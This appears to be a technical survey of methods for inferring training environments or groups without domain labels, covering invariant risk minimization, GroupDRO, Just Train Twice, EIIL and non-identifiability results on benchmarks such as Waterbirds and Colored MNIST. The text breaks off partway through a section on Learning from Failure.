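# Inferring Training Environments When Domain Labels Are Unavailable

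## Background: environments, groups and training without their labels

Environment inference is a family of machine-learning methods that automatically divide a training set into parts, so that a model trained on those parts performs better when the data change. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, count 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land among its 4,795 training images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created this imbalance deliberately. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto scenes from another, placing 95% of each kind of bird on its matching background.

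Most classifiers learn by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. On Waterbirds, a rule based only on the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, and the other 240 wrong. Only 56 of the training images show waterbirds on land, so misclassifying all of them lowers average training accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points.

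Something close to this happens in practice. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on Waterbirds with ERM. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the kind of image where it did worst.

Average accuracies on Waterbirds depend on how the average is computed, because the test set does not have the skew of the training set. In the test set, half of each kind of bird stands on the "wrong" background. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by weighting each kind of image by its share of the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, average over all test images, and the ERM average falls to 84.1%, with 69.1% on the worst kind of image. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) repeat these figures as their baseline in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. Two papers can therefore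 report averages 13 points apart for the same dataset and training method, mostly because they compute the average differently.

### Environments, groups and features

An environment, or domain, is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one camera or one year. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) treats a training set as several such parts, each with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels. A group is narrower, containing only examples that share both a label and the value of some attribute. The Waterbirds dataset, for example, has four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background.

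*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses "environment" and "group" interchangeably, but the difference matters in training. All examples in a group have the same label, so there is nothing to predict within a group, whereas an environment normally contains every class. Environments are easy to convert into groups. For example, *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) forms one group for each combination of label and environment.

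In Waterbirds, the background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes in other environments. The bird's shape is an invariant feature, whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment. Whether a feature is spurious or invariant depends on the set of environments. If every future photograph came from the same skewed source, the background would predict the label as well as it does in training.

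Worst-group accuracy is a classifier $f$'s accuracy on the group where it does worst, $\min_g P(f(x) = y \mid g)$. The 60.0% above is a worst-group accuracy.

### Four other standard datasets

CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict whether the person is blond. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model averaged 94.8% accuracy but reached 41.1% on its worst group.

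MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers tended to use words like "never" and "nothing" when writing contradictions, so negation became a clue to the label. The smallest of the six groups consists of the 1,521 pairs that contain a negation even though the second sentence follows from the first.

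CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic changes between training and test, includes 448,000 of them. Toxicity correlates with mentions of eight demographic identities, such as Black, Christian or female. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

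Colored MNIST (CMNIST) is an artificial task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits. The label is whether the digit is five or above, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so no rule that uses only shape can exceed 75% accuracy. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% at test.

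### Two aims that are easy to confuse

One aim is invariance, meaning that the model should work in environments that were absent from training. Koh and colleagues call this setting domain generalization, and their example is a tumour detector that learns from tissue slides at some hospitals and then has to work at another. The other aim is group robustness, meaning that the model should do well on every group at test time, where all the groups occur in training but some may be rare. Koh and colleagues call this setting subpopulation shift, and their example is CivilComments. Many tasks combine both aims. For example, Koh and colleagues' satellite-image dataset has training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later, and models are scored by their accuracy on the region of the world where they do worst.

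For Arjovsky and colleagues, the invariance aim is to find the model $f$ whose loss is lowest in the environment that suits it least:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes environments from which nobody has any data, and $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ in environment $e$. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that work on subpopulation shift replaces the maximum over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ with a maximum over the training environments only. This makes the problem far more tractable and lets researchers check whether a method succeeds, given enough test examples with group labels. They can't fully check a claim of invariance this way, because it also covers environments outside any test set.

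### The invariance condition and IRMv1

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the representation of an input, meaning the features that a model computes from it. The invariance condition, as Creager and colleagues state it, is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_2]$$

for every value $h$ and every pair of training environments. Among examples that look alike to the model, the expected label must not depend on where they came from. To check this one has to know the environment of every training example.

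In CMNIST, a model that sees only colour fails the condition, because about 80% of images with the colour that goes with "five or above" have that label in one training environment and about 90% in the other. A model that sees only shape meets the condition, because 75% of digits of five or above have that label in both environments. The shape model is less accurate in training, so ERM does not choose it. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test, where the link between colour and label reverses.

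A useless representation that maps every input to the same value can satisfy the condition too, so Arjovsky and colleagues combine it with a demand for low loss. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Solved exactly, that means one optimization nested inside another, so they train with a simpler objective, IRMv1:

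$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, and $w$ is a scalar multiplier on the model's output, fixed at 1. The gradient with respect to $w$ is zero in an environment when making the model more or less confident would not lower the loss there. The squared gradient is the invariance penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to accuracy.

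The colour-only model, trained with ERM on an equal mix of the two training environments, would settle on 85% confidence in the colour. That is too high where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and too low where it agrees 90% of the time. With the usual logistic loss, the gradients with respect to $w$ are about +0.087 and −0.087. When the data are pooled without environment labels, these gradients cancel and training leaves the model unchanged. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, which gives about 0.015, so a large $\lambda$ heavily penalises the colour rule.

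IRMv1 therefore needs an environment label for every training example, and the spurious feature must differ in strength between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of one dataset would not work, because both follow the same distribution. With the right labels, their model reached 66.9% accuracy on the CMNIST test environment. This is good evidence, but only for one constructed case. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), a later critique, describes a simple setting where IRM prefers an invariant predictor that generalizes worse.

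### GroupDRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) goes after the worst group directly. It minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. It needs the group of every training example, though not of any test example. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group, raises the weight of a group while its loss is high, and scales each training step by the weight of the group that the example belongs to.

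Large networks can fit every training example perfectly. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so GroupDRO, like ERM, has almost nothing left to optimize. On CelebA, with standard settings, both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy. Their results differed only when Sagawa and colleagues limited how closely the network could fit the data, either by stopping early or with a strong penalty on large weights. With the strong penalty, GroupDRO reached 84.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds. ERM fell to 21.3%, from 60.0% without the penalty, because a network that cannot fit every example and is trained only to minimize the average loss fits the rare groups poorly.

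GroupDRO tolerates some error in the groups. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with the attribute "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. However, they chose the lipstick attribute because it is closely related to gender.

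Good performance on the worst training group does not amount to invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with a small regression problem, in which $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \quad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \quad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A regression on $X_1$ alone has the coefficient 1 in both. A regression on both variables has lower training error and gives $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Minimizing the worst loss over the two environments is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of their losses, which always gives $X_2$ a large coefficient. A new environment that sets $X_2$ to a million would therefore make the predictions badly wrong. Someone who expects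 only new mixtures of the same environments would be right to keep $X_2$.

### Splitting first, training second

IRMv1 and GroupDRO both assume group labels, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes are rarely available in practice. One reason is cost. Liu and colleagues observe that labelling CivilComments requires someone to mark every identity mentioned in every comment. Creager and colleagues add privacy as a reason, and point out that even rich metadata (device, hospital, department) does not show which way of dividing the data is useful. Pezeshki and colleagues doubt that people are the right judges of how to group the data, since they may be unable to see the patterns that mislead a network.

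Sometimes the record of which environment each example came from existed but was discarded. The original digits behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would match. Shuffling destroys the information about what varies between sources, and it has been proven that pooled data alone are not enough to recover it.

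Methods for this situation mostly share a procedure with two stages.

1. Make a split. A reference model, usually an ERM model that is biased on purpose, learns from the pooled data, and its behaviour decides which part each example goes to. The result is an inferred split.
2. Train on the split. A fresh model learns from the same data, with the inferred parts in the place of the labels that people would have supplied.

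Methods differ in which behaviour of the reference model they use to split the training data. Liu and colleagues collect the examples it gets wrong into an error set. Creager and colleagues search for the split on which it most violates the invariance condition. In the training stage, one can run GroupDRO or IRMv1, or give some examples more weight.

This approach depends on the reference model having learned the spurious feature and little else. The Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa and colleagues show that this depends heavily on when training stops. After one pass through the data, ERM classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly, so almost all of that group would land in the error set. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, so the error set would be empty. Pezeshki and colleagues regard this sensitivity as the approach's basic flaw, because the obvious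 way to choose the stopping point is to measure worst-group accuracy on examples that people have labelled by group.

The parts of a dataset don't qualify as environments just because they visibly differ. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset on an arbitrary variable can create diverse environments but also introduce new spurious correlations or destroy the invariance we want to find.

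### Three levels of access to group labels

Yang and colleagues distinguish three situations by where group labels exist, and Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) sort current methods the same way in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*.

GroupDRO applies directly when both the training and validation data have group labels. Papers on inferred splits usually include it as a reference point for how much full label information helps.

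Some methods assume that people have labelled the groups in a small validation set but not in the training set. Garg and colleagues place the methods of Liu and colleagues and of Creager and colleagues in this category, together with deep feature reweighting (DFR). Liu and colleagues use the labels only to choose settings, such as how long to train the reference model. DFR uses them for training, keeping the network's features fixed and refitting the final classifier on a group-balanced validation set, a step known as last-layer retraining. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that anyone with a group-labelled validation set can reach state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy by retraining the last layer on it, without inferring groups or environments.

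When group labels are missing from both the training and validation data, a method must also choose its hyperparameters without them. For this setting, Garg and colleagues list GEORGE, which clusters the features of an ERM model, and ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. The method of Pezeshki and colleagues also needs no group labels. Yang and colleagues consider this setting the hardest and most realistic. In their benchmark, methods that need group labels use class labels instead when group labels are missing, so GroupDRO optimizes for the worst class.

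The validation-only setting remains common. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a method that uses a group-labelled validation set both to weight the training examples and to choose among models, and the validation-supervised methods it compares against also need such labels. A variant in the same paper uses only the class labels of the validation images, but the paper limits its claim for this variant to validation data that are representative of the test data. Waterbirds meets this condition by construction, because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds in both sets. They could do so only because they made the images themselves; for CelebA and MultiNLI they could not produce more examples of the rare groups. They expected tuning to be harder and noisier on a validation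 set with the same skew as the training data, which is what a random split of an ordinary dataset produces.

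## What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that pooled data do not determine which features are invariant, no matter how much data is collected. Anyone who infers a split into environments therefore relies on an assumption that the training data cannot confirm, and the first decision is which assumption to accept.

### Two processes that produce the same data

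Lin and colleagues start from an example with a binary label and two binary features, called shape and colour here after CMNIST. In the pooled data, both features match the label with probability 0.6375, only shape matches with probability 0.1125, only colour with probability 0.2125, and neither with probability 0.0375. Shape therefore matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%.

CMNIST's own process, in which shape is the invariant feature, produces these numbers. A fair coin sets the shape, the label copies it with probability 0.75, and the colour copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. Each environment supplies half of the data, so colour matches the label with probability 0.85 in the pool. The errors in shape and colour are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

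$$0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375, \quad 0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.1125, \quad 0.25 \times 0.85 = 0.2125, \quad 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375$$

In another process, colour is the invariant feature. A fair coin sets the colour, and the label copies the colour with probability 0.85. The shape copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. The average is 0.75, so the four products are the same as before.

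| Invariant feature | Data | Both match | Only shape | Only colour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Environment 1 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Shape | Environment 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Shape | Pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| Colour | Environment 1 | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.030 |
| Colour | Environment 2 | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| Colour | Pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

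Environment labels make the two processes easy to tell apart. If shape is invariant, it matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. If colour is invariant, it matches the label 85% of the time in both, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. With these environment labels, IRM picks the invariant feature in either case. Without them, only the pooled rows remain, and these are identical for the two processes.

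Guessing wrong about which feature is invariant can greatly reduce test accuracy. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time at test time. A model that predicts from colour alone will then score 85% if colour is invariant and 10% if shape is. ERM learns this model under both processes, because colour is right and shape wrong more often than the reverse (0.2125 against 0.1125).

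Optimising only for worst-group accuracy leaves the same ambiguity, because someone has to decide which groups matter. If each group pairs a label with a colour, predicting from shape gives 75% accuracy in all four groups, while predicting from colour gives 0% in two of them. If each group pairs a label with a shape, predicting from colour gives 85% in all four, while predicting from shape gives 0% in two.

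### The general result

Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends this to pooled data in general. An invariant feature here is a direct cause of the label. For any causal process that generates the data, another process generates exactly the same data with a different set of invariant features, including at least one that is spurious in the first process.

The proof rests on the fact that one can factor a joint distribution in any order. Write $X_v$ for the invariant features, $X_s$ for the spurious ones and $Y$ for the label:

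$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\, P(Y \mid X_s)\, P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

The right-hand side describes a procedure that draws the spurious features $X_s$ first, then the label given $X_s$, then the formerly invariant features given both. This procedure reproduces the data exactly, with $X_s$ as the cause of the label.

Lin and colleagues also have to show that each step is a proper causal mechanism, meaning a fixed function of earlier variables and independent noise. They do this by using a random number between 0 and 1 as the noise in each step. For example, if the label is 1 with probability 0.85 for some value of $X_s$, the function returns 1 whenever the random number exceeds 0.15. When there are several invariant features, the construction makes only one of them spurious.

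The theorem concerns only what can be inferred from inputs and labels. A method may still succeed if some further assumption holds about how networks learn, how people collected the data, or how a recorded date or location relates to the label. Lin and colleagues think earlier methods did well because such assumptions held in the cases their developers tried, and they ask researchers to state these assumptions explicitly in future work.

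### Coloured digits with the roles reversed

To test this on images, Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR, a variant of CMNIST in which the label follows the colour 85% of the time and the digit's shape is the spurious feature. They compared ERM and IRM with two methods that need no environment labels. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) is the split search by Creager and colleagues. *Learning from Failure* (LfF), by Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), gives more weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network.

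| Method | Environment labels | CMNIST, training | CMNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the invariant feature only | No | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |

EIIL relied on shape in both datasets, so it did as well on CMNIST as IRM with the true domain labels, but its accuracy on MCOLOR was only 17.8%, 62 points below ERM. ERM and LfF relied on colour in both, so they did well on MCOLOR and badly on CMNIST. Only IRM, which had the domain labels, did well on both. Averaged over the two datasets, test accuracy was 42.5% for EIIL and 47.3% for ERM.

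The training accuracies also fit the theory. For both ERM and LfF, they differ by only 0.1 points between the datasets, as one would expect if the pooled data follow the same distribution. Lin and colleagues chose MCOLOR because it breaks EIIL's assumption, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens in practice.

### The same problem in graphs

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) found the same obstacle in graph classification, where each input is a network, such as a molecule made of atoms and bonds. In their model, each graph contains an invariant subgraph and a spurious subgraph. A pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ describes each environment, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the invariant subgraph disagrees with the label and $\beta$ is the probability that the spurious subgraph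 does.

Suppose the invariant subgraph disagrees with the label 20% of the time in two environments, while the spurious subgraph disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are pooled in equal parts, both subgraphs disagree with the label 20% of the time, and swapping their roles doesn't change the pooled distribution. Chen, Bian and colleagues prove that some pairs of training sets have the same pooled distribution but different invariant subgraphs, so any learning algorithm fails on at least one of the two.

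Some graph methods generate new environments instead of inferring the original ones. They split each graph into an estimated invariant part and an estimated spurious part, then recombine parts from different graphs, keeping the label of the graph that supplied the estimated invariant part. If the two estimates are swapped, the true invariant subgraph is paired with random labels. For example, suppose each environment is described by the rates at which its invariant and spurious subgraphs disagree with the label. Environments of (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) then yield a new environment of (0.5, 0.15), in which only the spurious subgraph predicts the label.

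Chen, Bian and colleagues propose two assumptions that are meant to make the problem solvable. Variation sufficiency requires every spurious subgraph to have a different relation to the label in at least two training environments. Variation consistency requires the same subgraph, invariant or spurious, to be more strongly related to the label in every environment. They write that variation consistency resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but this seems to be wrong. There, colour matches the label more often than shape in every environment of both processes (80% against 75% and 90% against 75% in one, 85% against 80% and 85% against 70% in the other). Both processes satisfy the assumption and still produce the same pooled data. One would also have to know whether the stronger feature is the invariant one.

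Among earlier graph methods, CIGA assumes that the invariant subgraph is more strongly related to the label than the spurious one, and DisC assumes the reverse. CIGA reached 84.0% accuracy when Chen, Bian and colleagues made the invariant subgraph's relation stronger (0.8 against 0.6), but 43.6% when they made the spurious subgraph's relation stronger (0.9 against 0.7). Their own method, GALA, sorts training graphs by whether an assistant model predicts them correctly, and it reached 84.3% and 72.5% in the same two settings.

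GALA's results do not contradict the theorem. No two of its four synthetic datasets differ only by swapping the roles of the stable and unstable features, so the hardest comparison is missing. GALA also selects models on validation data whose spurious correlation is weaker than in the training data (0.7 versus 0.9). In its graph version of CMNIST, the validation set reverses the link between colour and label. Such validation sets contain information about which feature is unstable, so model selection supplies some of the knowledge that environment labels would have provided.

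### How much known environments must differ

Environment labels alone are not sufficient either. A small simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) has two features and 200 examples per environment. With two environments, the first feature alone and both features together each look invariant, and a third environment is needed to rule out the pair. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives general conditions for regression: omitting a truly invariant predictor must break invariance, adding a spurious one must create differences between environments, and spurious predictors must not exactly compensate for an omitted invariant one.

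Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how large the differences must be. In their main model, the invariant part of the input determines the label up to noise, and the label in turn affects the spurious part:

$$Y = \langle w^*, X_{\text{inv}} \rangle + \epsilon, \qquad X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)} Y + \eta^{(e)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ and $\eta^{(e)}$ are noise, and the vector $\mu^{(e)}$ sets how strongly each spurious feature follows the label in environment $e$. The separation $\gamma$ is the largest gap between two environments in any entry of $\mu^{(e)}$. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant part, even if every environment label is known.

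If the environments do differ, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

for $d$ input dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments. With fewer than half of $n^*$ examples, the worst-case error of every estimator stays above a fixed constant. With more than twice $n^*$, some estimator's error shrinks as the data grow. Halving the separation quadruples the data needed. Adding environments that are no more different from one another lowers the number of examples needed in each, but leaves the total the same.

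The formula also assumes that every spurious direction varies between environments, not just the one with the largest gap. Zhou and colleagues guarantee this with a condition that requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, or 17 for 20 features with 4 invariant ones. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their simulations with 20 features typically have only four environments. In those simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20%, about what random picking would give, to 100%.

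Zhou and colleagues' evidence from real images is weaker. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in the low-diversity setting to 86% in the high-diversity one, but ERM's also rose, from 68% to 84%, because the high-diversity setting also removed most of the bias from the training data. They also prove that, if an unproven hypothesis about the difficulty of a related search problem holds, an exhaustive search would find the invariant part in some cases where no fast algorithm can.

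An inferred split has to create differences of this kind itself, and it may do so for one spurious feature but not another. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) analyses a case with two independent spurious features, one more reliable than the other. A biased model follows the more reliable feature whenever they disagree. Splitting the examples into those the biased model classifies correctly and those it doesn't therefore makes the more reliable feature look unstable. The less reliable feature has the same relation to the label in both parts, so it looks invariant, and the best classifier under the invariance objective still uses it.

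### Are real data kinder than the counterexample?

Neural networks do not treat shape and colour as interchangeable, although the two are interchangeable in the example of Lin and colleagues. Nam and colleagues trained classifiers on images of coloured digits, 99% of which had the colour usually paired with their digit, and tested them on images where colour and digit were unrelated. A model trained to identify the colour scored 99.97%, so the correlation with the digit did not harm it. A model trained to identify the digit scored 50.34%, compared with 96.41% for the same network trained on unbiased images. Nam and colleagues concluded that a spurious feature harms a model only when it is easier to learn than the intended one.

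If that is so, a model trained with ERM that fails has probably learned the spurious feature, and its behaviour is a reasonable guide for splitting the data. This makes the assumption plausible for Waterbirds and for many known shortcuts. In MultiNLI, for example, models tend to predict that the second sentence follows from the first when they share many words. Chen, Xiong and colleagues note that accuracy drops by more than 25% on a dataset where this rule fails.

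But the argument depends on evidence that ERM has failed, which has to come from outside the pooled data. On MCOLOR, ERM scored 80.1% at test, so there was little to repair, and EIIL reduced the score to 17.8%. Someone with only the pooled data can't tell whether they have CMNIST or MCOLOR, so they can't tell whether EIIL will help or do serious damage.

The assumption is poor when the simple feature is the right one to use. A traffic light classifier should use colour, and a method that treats whatever is learned first as suspect would push it towards other features. Which features are easy to learn also depends on the network. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes digit images with a white patch in the bottom left corner for even digits and the bottom right for odd ones. A network that ignores position (Deep Sets) is unaffected by the patch, but an ordinary fully connected network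 learns to rely on it and does badly when the patch is placed at random.

A simulation by Lin and colleagues shows that how strongly each feature predicts the label also matters. The simulation has one invariant and one spurious feature, each a single number, and the spurious feature is less reliable in the later half of the data. The table shows how often each feature's underlying signal agrees with the label in the training data, and the worst accuracy over four test environments.

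| Invariant feature agrees | Spurious feature agrees, on average | ERM, worst test accuracy | EIIL, worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | about 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| 90% | about 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% |
| 80% | about 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% |
| 80% | about 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% |
| 80% | about 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% |

EIIL helps most when the spurious feature predicts the label much more strongly than the invariant feature does. It makes little difference when the two are equally predictive, and it lowers performance by about 40 points when the invariant feature is stronger. Users can measure how strongly any candidate feature predicts the label, but they also need to know which one is spurious to decide whether EIIL is safe to use.

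### What each family assumes

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, present TIVA, which divides the data by input attributes that are statistically independent of the label instead of relying on a biased first model. They assume faithfulness, meaning that independence in the data reflects the causal structure and is not the result of two effects cancelling by chance. An attribute independent of the label then cannot be an effect of the label, and it carries no information about the label once the invariant features are known, so it is safe to split on.

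TIVA splits the data on attributes that are independent of the label, and users can test this independence on pooled data. It is much harder to test whether every spurious feature varies with these attributes, because the spurious features are unknown. In the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, both shape and colour predict the label, so TIVA would have nothing to split on. Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM) clusters the data and assumes that spurious features differ more between clusters than invariant ones do. ZIN, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses a recorded variable such as time or location.

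The table below gives the assumption that each family uses in place of environment labels, and a situation in which it fails.

| Family | Methods | Assumption in place of labels | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving weight to a first model's mistakes | Just Train Twice, LfF | The first model learns the spurious feature before the right one | The right feature is easier to learn |
| Searching for the split that most breaks invariance | EIIL | The reference model relies heavily or entirely on the spurious feature | The right feature predicts the label better in the pooled data |
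| Splitting by mistakes on held-out data | XRM | Mistakes on held-out examples come from reliance on the spurious feature | The model has learned the right feature, or the labels are noisy |
| Clustering | GEORGE | Groups form separate clusters in the features of an ERM model | The model's features do not separate the groups |
| Clustering | HRM | Spurious features differ more between clusters than invariant ones | Invariant features differ more |
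| Recorded side information | ZIN | The record adds nothing about the label once the invariant features are known, and every spurious feature's relation to the label varies with it | The recorded variable is a direct cause or effect of the label |
| Attributes independent of the label | TIVA | Such attributes exist, faithfulness holds, and every spurious feature's relation to the label varies with them | Every input feature is related to the label |
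| Comparing graphs that share a label | CIGA | The invariant subgraph has the stronger relation to the label | The spurious subgraph has the stronger relation |
| Sorting graphs by an assistant model's mistakes | GALA | Variation sufficiency and variation consistency, and an assistant model whose mistakes expose the spurious subgraph | Swapping the two subgraphs' roles gives the same pooled data |

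## Upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, is based on the idea that networks learn the spurious feature before the right one. It trains a model briefly, identifies the training examples that model gets wrong, and gives those examples more weight in a second run.

1. Train a reference model with ERM for $T$ epochs (passes through the training data).
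2. Collect its error set, $E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\text{ref}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$.
3. Train a new model with ERM on a dataset that contains every example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

The second run therefore minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary ERM. Suppose the reference model uses only the background in Waterbirds. Its error set is then the 240 waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and with $\lambda = 19$ they together carry about as much weight as the other 4,555 images. A rule based on the background now gets about half of the total weight wrong, so the new model has to use the bird itself to do well.

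Liu and colleagues use group labels only to tune $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate and the weight penalty for worst-group accuracy on the validation set. JTT loses most of its advantage when they tune for average accuracy instead.

### Why the first model must be held back

A reference model that trains for too long has an empty error set even if it hasn't learned the right feature. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simplified classification problem. Each input has a core feature that determines the label, a spurious feature that agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and is faster to learn, and random noise unique to that example.

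Without the noise, an ERM model first relies on the spurious feature, then shifts to the core feature to classify the minority examples correctly. The noise lets the model recognise each minority example individually, so it never needs the core feature. Bayat and colleagues prove for a linear model that, under certain conditions, training accuracy approaches 100% while predictions on new data almost always follow the spurious feature.

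JTT avoids this by stopping the reference model early, before it fits the rare groups. Strong regularization can have the same effect. On Waterbirds, JTT works well only for $T$ between about 40 and 60 epochs.

Using a signal other than errors may remove the need for early stopping. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags suspected minority examples based on how a fully trained model responds to perturbed inputs. Retraining with the resulting groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, although the method flagged about twice as many examples as the minority groups contain. This is a single run on one dataset, so it is only weak evidence.

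### Two relatives: Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO

Learning from Failure (LfF), by Nam and colleagues, trains a biased model $f_B$ and a final model $f_D$ at the same time. It builds on the observation that when the spurious feature is easy to learn, the loss on examples that fit it quickly drops to nearly zero, while the loss on the remaining examples rises before it falls.

To keep $f_B$ biased, Nam and colleagues replace the usual cross-entropy loss (CE) with generalized cross-entropy:

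$$\text{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p_y^{\,q}\, \frac{\partial\, \text{CE}}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If $q = 0.7$, an example with $p_y = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual influence on the model, and one with $p_y = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. Whatever $f_B$ finds easy at the start therefore dominates its training. The final model uses ordinary cross-entropy, with a weight on each example:

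$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

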